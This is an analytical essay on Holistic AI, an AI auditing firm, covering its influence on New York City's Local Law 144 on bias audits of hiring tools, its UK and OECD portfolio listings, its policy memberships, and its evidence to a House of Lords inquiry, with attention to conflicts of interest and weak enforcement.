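In a comment to DCWP on 23 October 2022, Holistic AI warned that a mean is uninformative when there are outliers or when scores form two peaks. It also warned about small samples and asked whether auditors had to test combinations of sex and ethnicity. Two months later, the city replaced the mean with the median and made clear that audits must cover these combinations.

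The timing is consistent with the company's influence but doesn't prove that the company caused either change. DCWP attributed the revisions to issues raised in the comments but didn't name any commenters, and the first draft received 20 online comments, many with long attachments.

The company had less success in the second round. On 20 January 2023 it told the city that the new median formula could also give misleading results when scores had two peaks, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The city still adopted the formula. Holistic AI's public explainer is dated 23 January, the day of the second hearing, and the DCWP (2023) transcript lists no speaker from the company. The paper by Filippi and colleagues followed in February, after the city had dropped the mean and stopped taking comments, so it cannot have caused the switch to the median.

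The final rules responded to the problem of small samples by letting auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided that the summary explains why and gives the group's numbers. This was less than Holistic AI had hoped for, as it had told readers that the city might issue guidance or propose another metric for small samples. The New York Civil Liberties Union had also complained in October that the draft had no cutoff for small groups.

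A comment from BABL AI, a rival auditor, matches the final rules more closely. In DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), BABL AI asks the city to require audits of scoring tools to show the number of applicants in each group, as the final rules do.

### Which tools the law covers

The company's later research examined whether the law works. *Bias audit laws* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2024), a paper by four Holistic AI authors including both founders, argues that the city defined the covered tools too narrowly. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

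An employer can therefore avoid an audit by treating the score as one factor among several. The New York Civil Liberties Union gave DCWP the extreme example of an employer that gives two tools equal weight, so that the law covers neither. The type of technology matters less than how an employer uses it, and Hilliard (2025), in *Does NYC Local Law 144 apply to agentic AI HR systems?*, argued that the law can cover AI agents on that basis.

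Hilliard and colleagues also thought the penalties too small to deter anyone. The city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and it treats a missing audit and a missing notice as separate violations. If violations are counted by day, an employer that used a tool for five days a year with no audit or notice would owe $13,000, which may be less than the price of an audit. Hilliard and colleagues noted that the law does not specify whether to count by day or by candidate, and that counting by candidate would cost employers far more.

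They also objected that an audit of outcomes can miss unfair treatment inside the tool, such as problems in its training data. The required audit ignores age and disability as well. They preferred a New York State bill that would make auditors examine the training data, the features a model uses and whether those features stand in for protected characteristics. They admitted that employers might be even less willing to comply with the bill, because it would require them to reveal more.

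### Compliance and enforcement

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) is the best independent study of compliance. In it, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. About five months after enforcement began, they had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Hilliard and colleagues cite this study incorrectly, reporting 8 audits "within the first week". They also say their own company's earlier test used a cutoff at the mean score, but Filippi and colleagues had compared the groups' mean scores. Neither mistake changes their argument much, but the original studies are a more reliable source for the figures.

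Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law. An employer without a published audit may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, may have sent its notices by email, or may have commissioned an audit and withheld a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

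Hilliard and colleagues went further than this evidence allows when they concluded that the shortage of audits was "likely" due to employers using loopholes rather than breaking the law. A later official review suggests that many employers were breaking the law, or at least that the city wasn't catching those who did.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published that review in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective".

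The city had relied on complaints to enforce the law and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. The post adds that the city's hotline correctly directed only 3 of the Comptroller's 12 test calls. A complaint system suits this law poorly because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. The Comptroller's office made the same point in a newsletter that the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

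### A critic that sells the audits

The audits Holistic AI sells use the metrics its researchers criticise, according to *Holistic AI: NYC Bias Audits*, the company's entry in a British government collection of case studies. The city's rules require auditors to report those metrics. Holistic AI has also argued that the law should cover more tools and that clients should want more tests than the minimum, and it would benefit from either change.

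This interest hardly affects the argument about the median, since anyone can check the worked example with a table of the normal distribution. It also gave the company a reason not to make the argument, because doing so meant telling potential customers that the main number in its own product could mislead them.

The argument about scope depends more on judgement, but people who don't sell audits agree with it. The worker-side law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp warned in its comments to DCWP that employers would describe any tool as one part of a wider assessment, and Wright and colleagues reached a similar view from their study.

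The company's account of the public debate is less reliable. Hilliard (2023) wrote in *Key Takeaways from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's Second Public Hearing* that almost everyone who testified thought the definition of covered tools was too narrow. In the department's transcript, three of the first five speakers made that complaint, including the head of BABL AI, a competing auditor. The payroll company ADP welcomed the revised rules as helpful clarification and asked the city to again let companies use their own staff as auditors.

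Auditor independence is a harder problem for the whole industry. The city bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but one of the two usually pays for the audit. Chen, who sells audits himself, warned DCWP that this gives auditors a reason to keep clients happy, and recommended that the city employ people to check the auditors' work. An employer that buys an audit from Holistic AI can at least ask for the impact ratio at the cutoff it actually uses, alongside the official figure, as the company's researchers advise.

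## The UK portfolio and other work with policymakers

Holistic AI's New York audits also appear in the UK portfolio, the British government's collection of case studies of AI assurance techniques. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit, developed the portfolio with the trade association techUK and launched it on 7 June 2023. CDEI's *From principles to practice* (2023) explains that companies wanting to check their AI systems often didn't know which techniques existed or how to apply them.

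The CDEI later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, organisations that want to submit a case study can email the department. Neither the launch announcement nor DSIT's guide sets a test that a technique must pass.

DSIT matches each case study to the five principles in the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation:

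- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Holistic AI's entries on its audits and its governance platform cover the first four of the UK government's five AI principles, but not the fifth, on people's ability to challenge a decision that harms them.

### The five tools

Holistic AI announced that the September 2023 update had added five of its tools to the portfolio, and that a catalogue run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had already accepted them. In its OECD announcement, Holistic AI named the five:

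- **AI audits**, tailored to a client's system.
- **The governance platform**, called the Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform.
- **Bias audits** for New York City's Local Law 144.
- **Risk mitigation roadmaps**, which are step-by-step guides to reducing common technical risks.
- **An open-source library** of code for measuring and reducing bias.

In the entry on its audits, *Holistic AI: Audits*, the company describes four steps:

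1. **Triage:** Its team documents the system and gives it a risk level, based on the type of AI, the setting, the inputs and the outputs.
2. **Assessment:** The team checks for one or more of five risks. These are bias, leaks of private data, poor performance at the task (efficacy), failure under changed conditions or attack (robustness), and outputs that people can't understand (explainability).
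3. **Mitigation:** The team recommends fixes to the system itself or to the way the client governs and documents it.
4. **Assurance:** If the results and the fixes are good enough, the team declares that the system conforms to a standard, practice or regulation chosen in advance.

The main benefit the company claims is flexibility, since the client chooses which risks the audit covers and in how much depth. A declaration of conformity can therefore be very narrow. For example, a client could order an audit of privacy alone, which would not assess bias. Holistic AI can also give conditional assurance before the client has finished fixing higher-risk processes. Anyone who relies on such a declaration should ask which risks the audit covered and what the client still had to fix.

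The company also recommends the fixes and then judges whether the system passes, which accountants call a self-review threat. The only limitation it gives is that an audit may be shallower if the client restricts access to the system.

The platform entry, *Holistic AI: Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform*, describes software that rates AI systems red, amber or green for high, medium or low risk. It rates each system separately for bias, robustness, efficacy, transparency and privacy. The software assesses the risk from the technology and its use, then the existing safeguards, and recommends further ones.

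Much of the information comes from users, who answer questions about safeguards, documentation and tests. They can also upload data for the software to calculate whether outputs differ between groups, but this is optional, according to the entry. A green rating for bias could therefore be based on measurements or only on a client's description of its own procedures.

Holistic AI acknowledges that the ratings depend on accurate answers, which users may struggle to give if they have little technical background or did not help build the system. Many companies that buy AI from a vendor are in this position, yet in the entry Holistic AI also recommends the platform for checking purchased systems. It lists a single dashboard and an inventory of the AI in use as benefits, and these are plausible and easy for a buyer to check in a demonstration. It also claims that the platform can "significantly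 reduce" a system's risk, but gives no figures.

The colours are not legal categories either, although the company compares them to the EU's risk-based approach. Under the AI Act, a tool that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk no matter how good its safeguards are.

The third entry, *Holistic AI: NYC Bias Audits*, is an odd fit for a British collection. According to a note at the top, it does not directly relate to the UK principles but shows how a general technique may need tailoring to a particular law. The limitations sections are no substitute for an independent assessment. In this one, the company mentions doubts about whom the New York law covers and how the city would enforce it, but leaves out the weakness of the median formula, which its own researchers had described seven months earlier.

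### What a listing proves

Holistic AI wrote in a headline that its tools had been "accepted into" the UK portfolio. This is literally true but suggests that the tools passed a test. DSIT states that inclusion "does not represent a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation".

The company went further in its OECD announcement and called the tools "approved". OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains that toolmakers or third parties can submit tools, and that OECD staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity. A disclaimer on the same page says the tools are "not vetted or endorsed" by the OECD or its members. Both statements can be true only if the staff check the descriptions and not the tools, so "approved" is misleading.

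The two listings are not independent, because the UK portfolio is a partner of the OECD catalogue and DSIT planned for the portfolio's case studies to appear there too. Much of the text in OECD's *Holistic AI Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform* also matches techUK's *AI Adoption Case Study* (2024), a guest article by the company, so a buyer who finds the same description on several respected websites is reading only the company's own account.

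None of the three UK entries described above names a client or contains outcome data, such as how many faults the audits found or whether the fixes worked. The OECD listing's space for users to describe their experience is empty. In the techUK article, the company reported that it had assured over 100 projects covering more than 20,000 algorithms, but these figures don't measure the quality of its work. It also wrote that customers had seen less risk and better performance, but gave no measurements.

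### Why assurance is hard to judge

The British government has since acknowledged that buyers need a better way to judge these services. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and valued it at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Third-party firms, which check other organisations' AI, made up a fairly small part of the market.

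Auditors lack agreed standards, which Holistic AI listed as a barrier in the techUK article, so two of them can test the same model with different metrics and reach different verdicts. They may also lack access to information. Burges Salmon, a law firm, notes in its summary of the roadmap that companies without clear guidance may withhold information as a precaution. A favourable report might therefore mean that the system is sound, or that the auditor saw too little of it to find its faults.

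The UK government promised to convene a consortium to develop an AI assurance profession, write a framework of the skills that assurers need, and set up a fund for new techniques. The roadmap also proposed a voluntary code of ethics and work on what information auditors should get.

The government has since launched the consortium for an initial year. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and the founding members include the British Standards Institution, the national accreditation body UKAS and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. Holistic AI is not a founding member. A separate industry group, led by techUK, advises the consortium. BCS lists the code of ethics, the skills framework and the guidance on access to information as work for the first year.

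The fund was due to open for applications in spring 2026, according to the accountants' institute ICAEW. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed it as active in July, with a budget of £11 million, but named no recipients.

Separately, UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard. Accreditation should help buyers tell serious certifiers from the rest. But the standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate wouldn't show that a particular hiring model treats people fairly.

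The roadmap's plans could also change, since it dates from the Starmer government, which ended in 2026.

### Memberships and working groups

When it launched version 2.0 of its Tracker in 2024, Holistic AI described its founders as "active members, experts, and/or collaborators" in a long list of bodies and initiatives. The list included the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, a United Nations advisory body, the Council of Europe and a law, the EU AI Act. This wording could cover anything from a seat on a committee to a comment in a public consultation. The company didn't say which founder worked with the OECD network, when or in what role.

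In a press release, Holistic AI called itself an "inaugural member" of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group that helps the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop ways to measure and test AI. The list of inaugural members that NIST (2024) published on 7 February 2024 includes rivals such as BABL AI and Credo AI, but not Holistic AI. The company does appear on NIST's current list, updated on 20 October 2026, so it probably joined later.

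In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus towards measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST screens applicants and requires members to sign a research agreement, but it chooses among complete applications in the order they arrive. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limit what members can say publicly to a fixed statement, which says in part that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products under the consortium. Membership lets Holistic AI contribute to work such as draft standards for testing AI, but the list of members doesn't show whether it has.

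The founders' claimed role in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was probably smaller than it sounds. The code sets out how developers of models such as those behind chatbots can comply with the AI Act. Holistic AI named two of the working groups, on assessment and mitigation. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an open call that drew nearly 1,000 participants, who could comment in meetings or in writing. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the drafts. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the Commission. Holistic AI has not identified any passage that it changed.

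### Public money for an insurance product

Public funders have supported one of the company's products, a platform that helps insurers measure and manage the risks of AI. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Building trust in AI* (2026) confirms that a government grant supported the project's first phase, a feasibility study. The company has also completed a second phase, to develop and validate the platform, under a programme run by the national research funder UKRI.

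The case study values the second phase at about £1.12 million. It doesn't specify whether this was the grant or the total project cost, so the public contribution may have been smaller.

Funding is better evidence than a listing because a public body committed money to the idea. But the case study reports no test of whether the risk scores predict failures or losses, and it doesn't include the number of insurers using the platform. It describes the product as ready to commercialise and quotes only Koshiyama, one of the company's founders.

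### Evidence to the House of Lords

Holistic AI's best-documented contribution to British policy is the written evidence it submitted in September 2023 to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In its summary, Holistic AI recommended that four-stage audits play "a central role" in the UK's approach. These audits have the same steps as the ones it sells.

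Koshiyama then appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 8 November. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said the work began when the CDEI commissioned him and his colleagues at University College London to audit companies' AI systems in 2019 and 2020. They also wrote a report for it on the need for AI assurance. He said the word "assurance" came about partly because companies were frightened of audits. The CDEI, the government unit that later ran the portfolio, had therefore already paid for the founders' research, which may have shaped its thinking.

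His description of New York's law was less reliable. He told the committee that every employer in the city had to conduct a bias audit before using technology to recruit people, and that the US had good standards for which metrics to use and what was acceptable. The law covers only some hiring tools and sets no pass mark. Peers who wanted to copy the New York model would have needed to hear about these limits and the weakness of the median formula.

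The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) included a section on accredited standards and auditing in its final report. This doesn't show that Holistic AI persuaded the committee, because another witness at the same session, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, also called for third-party audits. In any case, the committee can only make recommendations.

### Should companies that sell audits advise on the rules?

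Companies like Holistic AI are worth listening to mainly because they know what happens during an audit. Koshiyama told the committee that his team had used the same process for housing associations, police services and recruitment. He had found open-source models easier to audit than closed ones, because auditing a closed system meant dealing with the company's IT department and developers. He also said that choosing metrics was fairly easy but agreeing on acceptable results was extremely difficult. A regulator with no experience of audits could easily spend its time on choosing metrics instead.

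Regulators also need outside help. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York and chair of Rapita Systems, told the same session that regulators would struggle to find the resources and skills to oversee AI.

The argument against mandatory audits is that they create customers for auditors. The committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Its concern was the race to dominate the AI market, but audit companies have a similar incentive to shape the rules. They may also favour the safeguards they can sell. McDermid said that most of the unsafe systems he had seen were flawed from the concept stage, so testing them before release came too late. Auditing the finished products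 would not have fixed those flaws.

Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few experts. Even the new British consortium includes organisations that stand to gain from a larger profession, since BCS hopes AI assurers will hold professional registrations and the British Standards Institution sells certification. It is more practical to ask vendors how audits work and where they fail, and to let people who don't sell audits decide whether the law should require them. On that basis, Koshiyama's account of how hard it is to set acceptable limits deserves more weight than his company's proposal to put its own four-step method at the centre of British policy.
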